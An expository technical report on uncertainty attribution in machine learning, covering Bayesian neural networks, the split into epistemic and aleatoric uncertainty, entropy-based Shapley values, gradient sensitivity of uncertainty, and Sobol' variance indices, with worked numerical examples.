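# Explaining where a probabilistic model's uncertainty comes from: sensitivity analysis, entropy-based Shapley values and related methods

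## What a probabilistic model's uncertainty is and what it means to explain it

A probabilistic model returns a probability for each possible outcome instead of a single best guess. For example, a weather model might give a 70 percent chance of rain, and a house-price model might give a price with a range around it. Uncertainty attribution is the part of explainable machine learning that traces this uncertainty back to the inputs. It scores each input feature, such as a house's age or floor area, by how much it increases or reduces the model's uncertainty. Most work on explainable machine learning explains the predictions themselves, but Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Predictive Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, studied which features affect the uncertainty of a network's predictions. Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single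 Metric Tells the Whole Story*, call the field that has since developed "explainable uncertainty quantification".

A prediction and its uncertainty can depend on entirely different features. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example with two independent features, X and Z, each uniform between 0 and 1. The outcome Y is normal with mean X and standard deviation Z. The best prediction of Y is X, so the usual explanation of the prediction gives X all the credit and Z none. But when X is 0.5, the 95% interval for Y is 0.30 to 0.70 if Z is 0.1, and −1.26 to 2.26 if Z is 0.9. Anyone who has to act on the prediction therefore needs to know Z, and the entropy-based scores proposed in the paper do give it credit.

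The right response to uncertainty depends on its source. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (Koenen, Battistin and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner with an uncertain forecast. The planner has to hedge against the uncertainty if it comes from a volatile input, but more data might remove it if the cause is a local shortage of historical data.

### Models that report their uncertainty

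Watson and colleagues wrote down the rule for Y themselves. A real model has to learn such a rule from a finite dataset, which adds another kind of uncertainty, because many rules may fit the same data about equally well.

The probabilities that a model assigns to the possible outcomes for one input x make up its predictive distribution. An ordinary neural network computes them from one fixed set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over the weights in place of single values. It starts from a prior distribution p(w), and the training data D turn this into a posterior distribution p(w | D) that favours the weights which fit. The predictive distribution then averages over all of them:

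$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

Weight settings that give similar predictions on the training data may give different predictions for a new input, which makes the averaged predictive distribution wider. With unlimited data, the posterior over the weights would shrink to a point and this source of spread would vanish.

Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a network of useful size, so practitioners approximate it. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) surveys the methods. Variational inference replaces the true posterior with a simpler distribution, typically an independent bell curve for each weight, which doubles the number of quantities to learn. Monte Carlo dropout takes less computation. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random units of a network. If it is left on after training, running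 the same input through the network fifty times gives fifty slightly different predictions. A deep ensemble trains several networks (commonly five) separately, each from different random starting weights, and averages their predictions. The trees of a random forest can also serve as ensemble members.

These approximations give different uncertainty estimates. Variational networks and Monte Carlo dropout tend to stay near one good solution, while the separately trained networks in an ensemble end up at different ones. Ensembles have consistently done better in benchmarks, according to Gillis and Trappenberg, though their lead narrows once each member's probabilities are well calibrated. Dropout in particular tends to underestimate a network's uncertainty about inputs far from its training data. Attribution methods carry over these errors because they can only divide up the model's estimated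 uncertainty.

### Two ways to split the total

Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right model, and more data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the outcome itself and remains even when the model is known. The distinction is disputed (Gillis and Trappenberg call it a modelling convention), but much of the work on attribution relies on it. In *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) derive two versions of the split, one for each common measure of spread.

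If the measure is variance, the split follows from the law of total variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x) = \mathrm{Var}_w\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x, w]\big) + \mathbb{E}_w\big[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x, w)\big]$$

For any fixed weights, the network predicts a mean and a variance. The variance of the means measures how much the predicted mean changes as the weights change. This is the epistemic part, because it comes only from not knowing the weights. The mean of the variances is the aleatoric part, the noise that remains on average when the weights are fixed. In an ensemble, each member provides one set of weights. Suppose one member forecasts 10 degrees with a variance of 1 and another forecasts 14 degrees with a variance of 3. The mean of the variances is 2. Both forecasts are 2 degrees from their average of 12, so the variance of the means is 4. The total variance is 6, and two thirds of it is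 epistemic.

Variance suits numerical outcomes. For categories the usual measure is entropy, which for a distribution p is

$$H(p) = -\sum_y p(y) \log p(y)$$

Entropy is measured in bits if the logarithm has base 2 and in nats if it is natural. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, or 0.69 nats, the maximum for two outcomes. A coin that lands heads 99% of the time has an entropy of 0.08 bits. For a continuous outcome, an integral replaces the sum, and entropy is negative if the distribution is narrow enough, so differences in entropy are safer to interpret than absolute values. The entropy of a normal distribution is ½ log(2πeσ²), which depends on the standard deviation σ but not the mean. In Watson and colleagues' example, the entropy of Y at any known input therefore depends only on Z.

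Koenen and colleagues use the same two coins to show how entropy divides. A friend picks one of them at random and tosses it. To someone who does not know which coin it is, heads has a probability of 0.745, and the entropy of the toss is 0.82 bits. To someone who does know, it is either 1 bit or 0.08 bits, 0.54 on average. The difference, 0.28 bits, is the mutual information between coin and toss: what it is worth, on average, to learn which coin the friend chose. Put the unknown weights of a network in place of the unknown coin, and this becomes the entropy split of Depeweg and colleagues:

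$$\underbrace{H[p(y \mid x)]}_{\text{total}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w\, H[p(y \mid x, w)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} = \underbrace{I(y; w)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

An ensemble of two members predicting a yes-or-no outcome illustrates the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. If one member assigns yes a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, the average is 0.5, so the total entropy is 1 bit. Each member's own entropy is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits, so 0.47 bits of the total are aleatoric and the other 0.53 are epistemic. If both members instead assign 0.5, the total is still 1 bit, but each member's own entropy is also 1 bit, so all of the uncertainty is aleatoric. The total entropy is the same in both cases, although more data could settle the members' disagreement in the first and would not reduce the uncertainty in the second.

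The law of total variance divides the uncertainty slightly differently. If yes is coded as 1 and no as 0, the disagreeing pair has a total variance of 0.25, of which 0.09 is aleatoric and 0.16 epistemic. The epistemic share is then 64 percent instead of 53. Explaining "the epistemic uncertainty" therefore involves choosing a decomposition before any attribution begins.

Mutual information can reasonably be called epistemic because, as Depeweg and colleagues show, it equals the expected drop in the entropy of the posterior over the weights once the true outcome at x is known. It therefore measures how much the model can expect to learn from one more label, which is what active learning (choosing which data points to label next) needs. They tested this on a curve with varying noise, using 750 training points clustered in three places. Mutual information was high in the gaps between the clusters,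 but total entropy did not identify the gaps. After 150 rounds of active learning, a network that chose its data by mutual information reached a test log-likelihood of −1.79 (higher is better), against −1.92 for one that used total entropy. The margin was wider on a simulated control problem with complicated noise, at 1.18 against 0.57. It almost vanished on a problem where mutual information and total entropy rise and fall together.

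These results depend on a decent approximation to the posterior. The setting that Depeweg and colleagues chose gave a split similar to the one from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that serves as the gold standard. Other settings, including standard variational inference, did not.

### From a quantity to a score for each feature

Whichever measure and part the user picks, the result is a function h, the uncertainty estimator, which takes an input and returns an amount of uncertainty. It replaces the prediction function f that attribution methods usually explain. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines attribution narrowly, as the division of a single prediction into contributions from the features. It treats explanation as a wider category that can include rules, similar examples and counterfactuals, which are altered inputs that would have led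 to a different output.

Their definition covers local attribution, which explains why the model is unsure about one input, such as a particular patient. Global attribution asks which features matter over a whole dataset. The two can differ even in sign, as an example from Watson and colleagues shows. A feature X equals 1 in 80 percent of cases and 0 in the rest. The outcome Y is 1 with probability 0.75 if X is 1, and with probability 0.5 if X is 0. Before X is known, the probability that Y is 1 is 0.7 and the entropy is 0.88 bits. Learning that X is 1 lowers the entropy to 0.81 bits, while learning that X is 0 raises it to 1 bit. Over the whole population, knowing X lowers the entropy by 0.03 bits on average, and no feature can raise it on average. But in the 20 percent of cases where X is 0, the feature is a source of uncertainty, so its local attribution should be positive.

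Methods also differ in the access they need. Gradient methods must differentiate through the model, while model-agnostic methods need only its inputs and outputs. Model-agnostic methods can therefore also be used on a forest of decision trees or a commercial system whose weights are secret.

### The Shapley value

With a single feature, the score is a plain difference in entropy. With several, a feature's effect depends on which of the others are already known, and some rule has to settle the order. The most popular rule comes from Lloyd Shapley, who devised it in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. The features are the players. A value function v gives each subset S of the features a payoff, which for present purposes is the uncertainty that remains when only the features in S are known. With d features in all, the Shapley value of feature j is

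$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\} \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The term in square brackets is the marginal contribution of j, the change in payoff when j joins the features in S. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the features in S come before j in a random ordering of all the features. So the Shapley value is a feature's average marginal contribution over all orderings.

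Suppose a model has two features, and its uncertainty is 1.0 bit when neither is known, 0.6 when only the first is, 0.9 when only the second is, and 0.3 when both are. Learning the first feature first lowers the uncertainty by 0.4, and learning the second then lowers it by 0.3. In the opposite order, the second feature lowers it by 0.1 and the first then lowers it by 0.6. Averaging over the two orders gives scores of −0.5 for the first feature and −0.2 for the second. They add up to −0.7, which is the whole change from 1.0 to 0.3. The scores always sum to the payoff for all features minus the payoff for none, which is called the efficiency property.

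Simpler rules don't guarantee that the scores add up to the total drop in entropy. If we credit each feature with the drop it produces alone, the scores are −0.4 and −0.1, which leaves 0.2 bits of the drop unexplained. If we credit each with the drop that would be lost by removing it from the full set, the scores are −0.6 and −0.3, which overshoots the total by 0.2 bits. The two features reduce entropy more together than the sum of their separate reductions, and the Shapley value splits this surplus evenly between them.

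Shapley proved that his rule is the only one with efficiency and three other properties: interchangeable features get equal scores, a feature that never changes a payoff gets zero, and the scores are linear in the payoffs. Total uncertainty is the sum of an epistemic and an aleatoric part at every input. So if the payoffs are averages of h over the unknown features, linearity means that a feature's score for total uncertainty is the sum of its epistemic and aleatoric scores.

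The formula does not define what it means for a feature to be unknown. The common approach is to fill in the missing feature with values from a reference distribution and average the results. The values might come from the whole dataset or only from cases that resemble the input in its known features, and these options are guaranteed to agree only if the features are independent. Sarpong and Commey show how much the choice of reference matters with the function x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). If the reference point is (0, 0), each feature gets ½. If it is (1, 0), the second feature gets everything, because it is the only one that differs. Both answers are correct for their own reference points. The survey's central claim is that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method", and this applies equally to uncertainty.

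The other difficulty is the amount of computation. The exact formula needs a payoff for each of the 2^d subsets of d features, and computing them all is generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. Software therefore samples orders or subsets at random, so the scores it returns are estimates.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Three lines of research connect uncertainty and explanation. The first, uncertainty attribution, explains why a model is uncertain about a given outcome. In the example with X and Z, it attributes the uncertainty to Z at an input where Z is 0.9. The second is about how uncertain an explanation is, and the third is about how uncertainty in the inputs spreads through a fixed model.

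In *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty*, Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye (2024) distinguish "uncertainty explanation" (explaining a model's uncertainty, the subject of this report) from "explanation uncertainty" (how uncertain an explanation is, the subject of their paper). They run the same explanation method on every member of an ensemble, or on every pass of a network with dropout, and compute the mean and spread of the resulting scores. A large spread means that the explanation changes from one version of the model to the next. They test this approach by randomizing the network's weights layer by layer, which should make the explanations less certain. On a housing dataset, only ensembles passed consistently, and the explanations from Flipout, a variational method, became more certain as its weights were randomized.

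An explanation can be uncertain even when the model is not, and *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that the model may not even be probabilistic. Some explanation methods add their own randomness. LIME, for instance, perturbs an input at random and fits a simple model to the responses, so two runs on the same deterministic model can rank the features differently. *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI* (2025) studies how small disturbances in the input and in the model's weights affect the explanation. An explanation that hides the model's uncertainty is perhaps more dangerous. LIME works from point predictions, and *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) warns that such an explanation can lend false confidence to a prediction about which the model is highly uncertain.

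Still, the confusion has some basis, because the two kinds of uncertainty often occur together. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) computes Shapley values as ranges instead of single numbers. In random forests, the ranges tend to be wider where the two most likely classes have similar probabilities. In a special case, the two kinds even coincide. Schiller and colleagues restate a result by Bley and colleagues that the variance of an explanation method's scores across an ensemble can itself serve as an uncertainty attribution if the method is linear in the prediction and its scores for each member add up to that member's output. Methods that rely on random sampling, such as LIME, do not meet these conditions.

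How input uncertainty spreads through a fixed model is an older question, studied mostly by engineers. Ranftl, Rolf and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics*, give the example of a simulation that computes stress in the wall of the aorta from material properties that nobody knows exactly. The simulation may be fully deterministic. Its output is random only because its inputs are, as *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) explains. Sensitivity analysis divides the variance of the output among the inputs. For an output X₁ + 2X₂ with independent inputs of variance 1, the output variance is 1 + 4 = 5, and X₂ accounts for 80 percent of it. In Watson and colleagues' example, by contrast, the model receives the exact values of X and Z, and Y remains uncertain. If an instrument measured X with an error of 0.1, the predicted mean would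 also be off by 0.1, but that error would come from the instrument.

Sensitivity analysis also works on a model's uncertainty. *A new paradigm for global sensitivity analysis* (2024) allows the function under study to be any system that takes inputs and returns outputs, including a machine-learning model. An uncertainty estimator is such a function, and analyzing it shows which features make the model's uncertainty vary across the data. In the example with X and Z, an estimator that returns the standard deviation of Y varies only with Z, so Z receives the entire score and X receives zero.

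## Gradients of uncertainty in Bayesian neural networks

The most direct way to apply sensitivity analysis to an uncertainty estimator is to differentiate it with respect to each input feature. A feature gets a high score if a small change in it makes the model much more or much less certain. Depeweg and colleagues developed this method in 2017 for one kind of Bayesian neural network and presented it at the ESANN conference in 2018. In *Getting a CLUE*, Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) wrote that they knew of no other method for interpreting uncertainty estimates.

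Ordinary sensitivity analysis measures how strongly the output of a network f reacts to each feature i, averaged over N test inputs:

$$I_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial f(x_n)}{\partial x_{n,i}}\right|$$

For f(x) = 3x₁ − 2x₂, the scores are 3 and 2. Backpropagation computes the derivatives for all features in a single pass. Depeweg and colleagues apply the same formula to the model's epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately, in place of f. Each feature therefore has three scores, one for the mean prediction and one for each type of uncertainty.

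### A network with a random input

A standard Bayesian neural network for regression treats the outcome as a fixed function of the features plus noise of constant size. Its aleatoric uncertainty is the same for every input, so no feature can affect it. Depeweg and colleagues therefore used a network with an extra input z, a random number that stands for whatever influences the outcome but is missing from the features:

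$$y = f(x, z; w) + \varepsilon, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \gamma), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma)$$

The network processes z together with the features, so it can turn z into noise of almost any shape, and the amount of noise can vary with the input. Depeweg's doctoral thesis, *Modeling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty with Bayesian Neural Networks and Latent Variables* (2019), gives the example of data that follow 10 sin x half the time and 10 cos x the other half. A network with constant noise can only predict a wide band around the average of the two curves. A network that also takes z as an input can learn to follow one curve when z is positive and the other when z is negative.

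During training, the algorithm estimates z for every data point along with the weights. The z of a new input is unknown, so the model draws it from the prior. The posterior is again an approximation, with an independent normal distribution for each weight and each z. Depeweg and colleagues fitted it with the training setting they had already checked against Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

### Three sensitivities for each feature

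At each test input, the method draws 200 sets of weights and, for each set, 200 values of z, which makes 40,000 outputs. Averaging the 200 outputs that share a set of weights removes most of the noise, so the spread of these averages measures the epistemic part. The spread of the outputs within each set measures the aleatoric part. These are the two terms of the law of total variance, and the method takes the square root of each to put them in the units of y:

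$$\sigma_{\text{epi}}(x) = \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_w\big(\mathbb{E}_z[f(x,z;w)]\big)}, \qquad \sigma_{\text{ale}}(x) = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_w\big[\mathrm{Var}_z(f(x,z;w))\big]}$$

The new scores are the average absolute slopes of these two standard deviations:

$$I_i^{\text{epi}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial \sigma_{\text{epi}}(x_n)}{\partial x_{n,i}}\right|, \qquad I_i^{\text{ale}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial \sigma_{\text{ale}}(x_n)}{\partial x_{n,i}}\right|$$

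Suppose a network is run with two sets of weights and two noise draws for each. The first set gives outputs of 9 and 11, and the second gives 11 and 17. The averages are 10 and 14, so the epistemic standard deviation is 2. The variances within the sets are 1 and 9, which average to 5, so the aleatoric standard deviation is √5, or about 2.24. Now suppose that raising one feature by 0.1, with the same random draws, raises both outputs of the second set by 0.2 and leaves those of the first unchanged. The averages become 10 and 14.2. The mean prediction rises from 12 to 12.1 and the epistemic standard deviation from 2 to 2.1, so the feature has a slope of 1 for each. The variances within the sets do not change, so the aleatoric slope is 0.

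The method needs no retraining, and its computation time hardly depends on the number of features, unlike that of exact Shapley values. It also needs no reference distribution, because it evaluates the model only at real inputs. The nested sampling takes the most computation, but with fewer noise draws, the method would count more of the noise as epistemic uncertainty. Even if the weights are known exactly, noise with a standard deviation of 3 makes the averages of 200 draws vary with a standard deviation of 3/√200, or about 0.21, and the method counts this variation as epistemic.

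Taking square roots also means that a feature's epistemic and aleatoric scores do not add up to its score for the total. In the example with four outputs, the variances 4 and 5 add up to the total variance of 9, but the standard deviations 2 and 2.24 do not add up to the total standard deviation of 3. Depeweg and colleagues leave out the constant noise ε, which has no slope of its own but would still change the aleatoric score. If the noise from z has a standard deviation of 0.2 and a slope of 1.5, adding constant noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 lowers the slope of the combined standard deviation to about 0.56.

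### Tests on artificial and benchmark data

Depeweg and colleagues call their experiments an exploratory study. The first uses an artificial function with two features:

$$y = 7\sin(x_1) + 3\,|\cos(x_2/2)|\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

The mean of y depends only on x₁ and the noise only on x₂. The 500 training points cover x₂ evenly from −4 to 4, but their x₁ values follow an exponential distribution that starts at −4, so only about 25 of them lie above 2. The network had two hidden layers, and the results are averages over five repetitions. As expected, the epistemic sensitivity came from x₁ and the aleatoric sensitivity from x₂. The formula for y determines the right answer only for the aleatoric sensitivity, because epistemic uncertainty depends on where the data lie. Here the data become scarce along x₁, the feature with which the mean varies.

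The other experiments use eight regression datasets from UCI, a public machine learning repository. Epistemic sensitivities were more prominent in Boston Housing (506 data points) and Concrete Strength (1,030), and aleatoric ones in Protein Structure (45,730) and Wine Quality Red (1,599). Depeweg and colleagues attribute the differences to the size of the datasets and probably also to how varied the data are. Size alone cannot explain why the wine and concrete results differ.

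Network size also affects the uncertainty estimates. A network that is too small treats structure it cannot fit as noise, which raises aleatoric uncertainty, while one that overfits has too much epistemic uncertainty. Depeweg and colleagues therefore chose the number of hidden units by test log-likelihood, which for Boston Housing was −2.39 with 40 units per layer and −2.66 with 80.

Even a well-chosen network may not separate aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty cleanly. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) cites an observation by Mucsányi and colleagues that estimates of the two often rank inputs in a similar order. When they do, a feature may score highly on both for the same reason.

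The power plant dataset has 9,568 hourly averages from a plant that combines gas and steam turbines, and the task is to predict the plant's electrical output. Depeweg and colleagues found that features 1 and 2, which they identify as temperature and ambient pressure, were the main sources of aleatoric uncertainty. They attribute this to the influence of both features on a complex combustion process, about which the dataset's four features give only limited information. When a feature has high aleatoric sensitivity, they advise looking for unmeasured variables that depend on it and might explain the noise.

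But feature 2 may not be ambient pressure. The variable table in the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Combined Cycle Power Plant* (2014) lists exhaust vacuum second and ambient pressure third. Exhaust vacuum is measured at the steam turbine, while the other three features affect the gas turbine. If the network received the columns in that order, the combustion explanation does not fit feature 2, and an engineer who followed the advice would look for the missing variable in the wrong part of the plant.

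The second case that Depeweg and colleagues discuss in detail is the naval dataset, where the task is to predict how far the compressor of a frigate's gas turbine has decayed from 16 measurements. Two of these, the temperature and pressure of the air entering the compressor, have the same value in all 11,934 rows. OpenML, another public repository, removed both columns for this reason. In the experiment, these two measurements had little effect on the mean prediction but a high epistemic sensitivity. Depeweg and colleagues explain that the model learned no effect for a feature that never changes, but would become highly uncertain if that feature did change.

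This warning is useful because the standard score, computed for the mean, would suggest that air temperature is irrelevant, when in fact it never varied in the training data. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks through Input Uncertainties* (2018) argues more generally that a feature with little influence on the prediction may be the more worrying one if it causes large changes in uncertainty. Depeweg and colleagues recommend monitoring features with high epistemic sensitivity and keeping them in the range where the model's uncertainty is low.

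The explanation is right about changes of some size, but a gradient measures only infinitesimal ones. Suppose the output is g + wc, where c is a feature that is always 0 in the data and g is the rest of the network's output, with an epistemic standard deviation of 0.5. The data contain no information about the weight w, so it keeps its prior, a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The epistemic standard deviation is then

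$$\sigma_{\text{epi}}(c) = \sqrt{0.25 + c^2}$$

The model's uncertainty is 0.5 at c = 0, 1.12 at c = 1 and 2.06 at c = 2, so moving c away from 0 substantially increases it. But the curve is flat at c = 0, where every test input lies, so the exact score is zero.

In a full network, the exact slope can differ from zero if the weights on the constant feature do not average to zero. Sampling error also produces a positive score. With 200 draws, the chance correlation between w and g averages about 0.06 in absolute value, which gives c a score of about 0.06 in this example. These errors do not cancel over the test inputs because the formula takes absolute values. The published results do not show how much either effect contributes to the naval finding. Changing the air temperature by a few degrees and measuring the uncertainty again would be a more direct test.

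The uncertainty estimates in this case were inaccurate. In Depeweg's thesis, the same type of network predicted much larger errors on the naval data than it actually made.

### Slope and level

In the artificial function, the standard deviation of the noise is 3|cos(x₂/2)|, so anyone can compare the level of the aleatoric uncertainty with its slope:

| x₂ | Noise level (standard deviation) | Slope of the standard deviation | Slope of the variance | Slope of the entropy (nats) |
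|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.57 | 2.12 | −1.06 | −4.50 | −0.50 |
| 3 | 0.21 | −1.50 | −0.64 | −7.05 |

At x₂ = 0, the noise is largest and is due entirely to x₂, but the slope is zero, so this input adds nothing to the feature's score. At x₂ = 3, the noise has almost vanished and the slope is near its maximum. Because the score measures where uncertainty changes, it can be zero where a user most wants to know why the model is unsure.

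Averaging the absolute slope over the dataset does not solve the problem, because adding a constant to the noise leaves the slope unchanged. Over the range from −4 to 4, the average noise level is 1.64 and the average absolute slope is 1.06. If the noise were larger by 10 everywhere, the average level would be 11.64, but the average absolute slope would still be 1.06. An explanation of the level has to compare the noise at an input with a reference value, such as the average. For example, the noise at x₂ = 0 is 1.36 above average, all of it due to x₂.

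The criticism applies to sensitivity analysis in general. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) points out that sensitivity analysis explains a variation of the function rather than its value. For a network that detects cars, it identifies what would make an image more or less like a car, not what makes it a car. Depeweg and colleagues cite this tutorial for the general drawbacks of sensitivity analysis and concede that these also apply to uncertainty.

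An operator who wants to know whether a slight drift in a sensor reading will make the model less reliable needs the slope of the uncertainty at the current reading. The slope is less helpful for deciding which missing measurement would explain the noise, because a process can be very noisy even if the noise barely changes with the inputs.

The result also depends on the measure of uncertainty, as the last two columns of the table show. The variance is steepest at 1.57, where the standard deviation has only a moderate slope. The entropy is far steeper at 3, where there is little noise, because it responds to relative changes. In the example by Watson and colleagues, where Z is the standard deviation of Y, the slope of the standard deviation is 1 at every input. The slope of the entropy is 1/Z, or 10 when Z is 0.1 and 1.1 when Z is 0.9, so under entropy Z gets its highest score where the model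 is most certain. The method by Antorán and colleagues works with any measure of uncertainty, including entropy, so it can be used for classification, but the user has to choose the measure.

### Other limits of the gradient

Raising x₂ from 3 reduces the noise in the artificial function, while raising it from −3 increases it. Without absolute values, these effects would cancel and x₂ would get an average score of zero. Taking absolute values prevents this, but the score then doesn't show whether higher values of x₂ make the model more or less certain. A local version of the method would not have this problem, because the derivative at a single input keeps its sign.

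The sensitivity scores depend on each feature's units, because a slope is a change per unit of the feature. Measuring the power plant's ambient pressure in bars instead of millibars would multiply its score by 1,000. The usual remedy is to rescale every variable to a standard deviation of 1, as Depeweg does for the regression experiments in his thesis. The published scores for the artificial data also look rescaled, since the chart's axis runs to about 2 and the true slope of the mean along x₁ averages about 2.2 after rescaling, compared with about 5.1 in raw units. Rescaled scores depend on how widely each feature varies in the training data, and a constant feature can't be rescaled because its standard deviation is zero.

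Depeweg and colleagues mention that the method considers "every variable in isolation", so it can miss the effect of changing features jointly. If the noise level is |x₁x₂|, both slopes are zero at the point (0, 0), although raising both features to 1 raises the noise from 0 to 1. Real features also tend to move together. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Condition Based Maintenance of Naval Propulsion Plants* (2014), the naval data come from a simulator that describes the state of the system with three numbers: the ship's speed setting, the decay of the compressor and the decay of the turbine. Each derivative describes a change in one of the 16 measurements while the other 15 stay fixed, which no ship can produce. The dependence between measurements may also explain why the axis for the sensitivity of the mean runs to 20 in this dataset and to no more than 3 in the others.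 A network can give large, opposite weights to measurements that always move together, and their effects cancel on real data.

The scores do not add up to the total uncertainty. At x₂ = 0 in the artificial function, both features have an aleatoric slope of zero while the noise level is 3, so the scores explain none of the noise. *Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) requires the scores from its own method to add up to the uncertainty. It also reports that plain gradients of uncertainty are noisy and often vanish because the uncertainty estimates are small. On images, these gradients can highlight scattered pixels with no interpretable pattern.

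Like every gradient method, this one needs derivatives, so it does not work on a forest of decision trees. The forest's output is constant between the thresholds at which the trees split, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the thresholds. The output also has no derivative with respect to a categorical feature, such as country or blood type. Networks built from rectifiers, like the one Depeweg and colleagues used, have gradients, but these can jump. Montavon and colleagues illustrate this with the function max(x₁, x₂), where an arbitrarily small step across the line x₁ = x₂ moves the entire score from one feature to the other. Averaging over many sets of weights should soften such jumps, since each set has its kinks in different places.

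When a network has thousands of inputs, the gradient can also point away from realistic data. Antorán and colleagues took an image of a handwritten digit that a network was uncertain about and changed its pixels in the direction of greatest sensitivity. The network became more certain, but the image looked like noise and didn't show which part of the digit was ambiguous.

For most data, there are no known correct scores to check the computed ones against. Depeweg and colleagues knew how the data arose only for the artificial function, and they interpreted the benchmark results after seeing them. Depeweg acknowledges in his thesis that there is "no direct way to evaluate the quality of the results".

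## Sensitivity of the whole predictive distribution and of output variance

A gradient describes the effect of small changes in one feature at a time. Variance-based sensitivity analysis divides the variance of a model's output among its unknown inputs. It varies all of them over their whole range, so it also captures effects that appear only when several change together. *Uncertainty-aware Sensitivity Analysis Using Rényi Divergences* (Paananen, Andersen and Vehtari, 2019) uses a method closer to gradients, but measures how much the entire predictive distribution changes between neighbouring inputs. Neither approach isolates the features that make a model unsure about a given input.

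### Dividing the variance of an output

If the inputs are independent, any function Y = f(X₁, …, X_d) with finite variance splits into a constant, one part for each input alone, one for each pair, and so on. These parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of Y. Let σ²_u be the variance of the part that belongs to the set of inputs u, and let X₋ᵢ stand for all inputs except Xᵢ. The mathematician Ilya Sobol' defined two indices for each input:

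$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\{i\}}}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}, \qquad T_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X_{-i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)} = \frac{\sum_{u \ni i}\sigma^2_u}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

The first-order index Sᵢ is the share of the output variance that Xᵢ explains alone. The total index Tᵢ also includes the variance from every interaction involving Xᵢ. An input with a large first-order index is important, and one with a tiny total index can stay fixed at any value in its range. In a flood-cost model that Owen (2016) describes in *Sobol’ Indices*, the year's highest river flow has a total index of 0.48, and the length of the river stretch has a total index below one millionth.

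If Y = X₁ + X₁X₂, where X₁ and X₂ are independent and standard normal, then Y has a variance of 2. X₁ alone contributes 1, and the product X₁X₂ contributes the other 1. X₂ alone contributes nothing, because the mean of Y is 0 for every value of X₂. X₁ therefore has a first-order index of 1/2 and a total index of 1, while X₂ has a first-order index of 0 and a total index of 1/2.

A computer can estimate the total index without the formula for Y by running the model, redrawing one input, running the model again, and taking half the mean squared change in Y. Redrawing X₂ changes Y by X₁ times the difference between two standard normal draws. The mean square of this change is 2, and half of it is 1, which is indeed half the variance of Y.

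The first-order indices in this example add up to 1/2 and the total indices to 3/2, because the interaction counts for neither input in the first case and for both in the second. Art Owen solved this problem in 2014 with the Shapley value. The payoff for a set of inputs is the variance they explain, Var(E[Y | X_S]). Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, restate his result that for independent inputs the Shapley value reduces to

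$$\phi_j = \sum_{u \ni j} \frac{\sigma^2_u}{|u|}$$

Each interaction is thus split equally among its members:

| | First-order index | Shapley share | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
| X₂ | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Sum | 1/2 | 1 | 3/2 |

The Shapley share lies between the two Sobol' indices if the inputs are independent. The indices take less computation, so *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects* (2024) recommends the Shapley share only if the gap between them is large or the inputs are dependent. Watson and colleagues' entropy scores are also Shapley values, with a payoff based on entropy rather than variance.

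Dependence between inputs causes more problems for the Sobol' indices than for the Shapley value. Song, Nelson and Staum (2016), in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis*, found that first-order and total indices can misjudge an input's importance even when used together. Owen and Prieur show that the Shapley shares still sum to 1 and never become negative, but an input can get credit for the information it carries about another. If Y is X₁, and X₂ has a correlation of 0.8 with X₁, then X₁ gets a share of 0.68 and X₂ gets 0.32. The first-order index of X₁ is 1 and its total index is only 0.36, the reverse of their usual order, because X₂ already provides most of the information X₁ would add.

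### A fixed model and an uncertain one

All these shares are for a fixed function, so once we measure X₁ = 2 and X₂ = 3, Y is exactly 8 and no variance is left to divide. A Bayesian neural network's prediction can still be uncertain when all its inputs are known.

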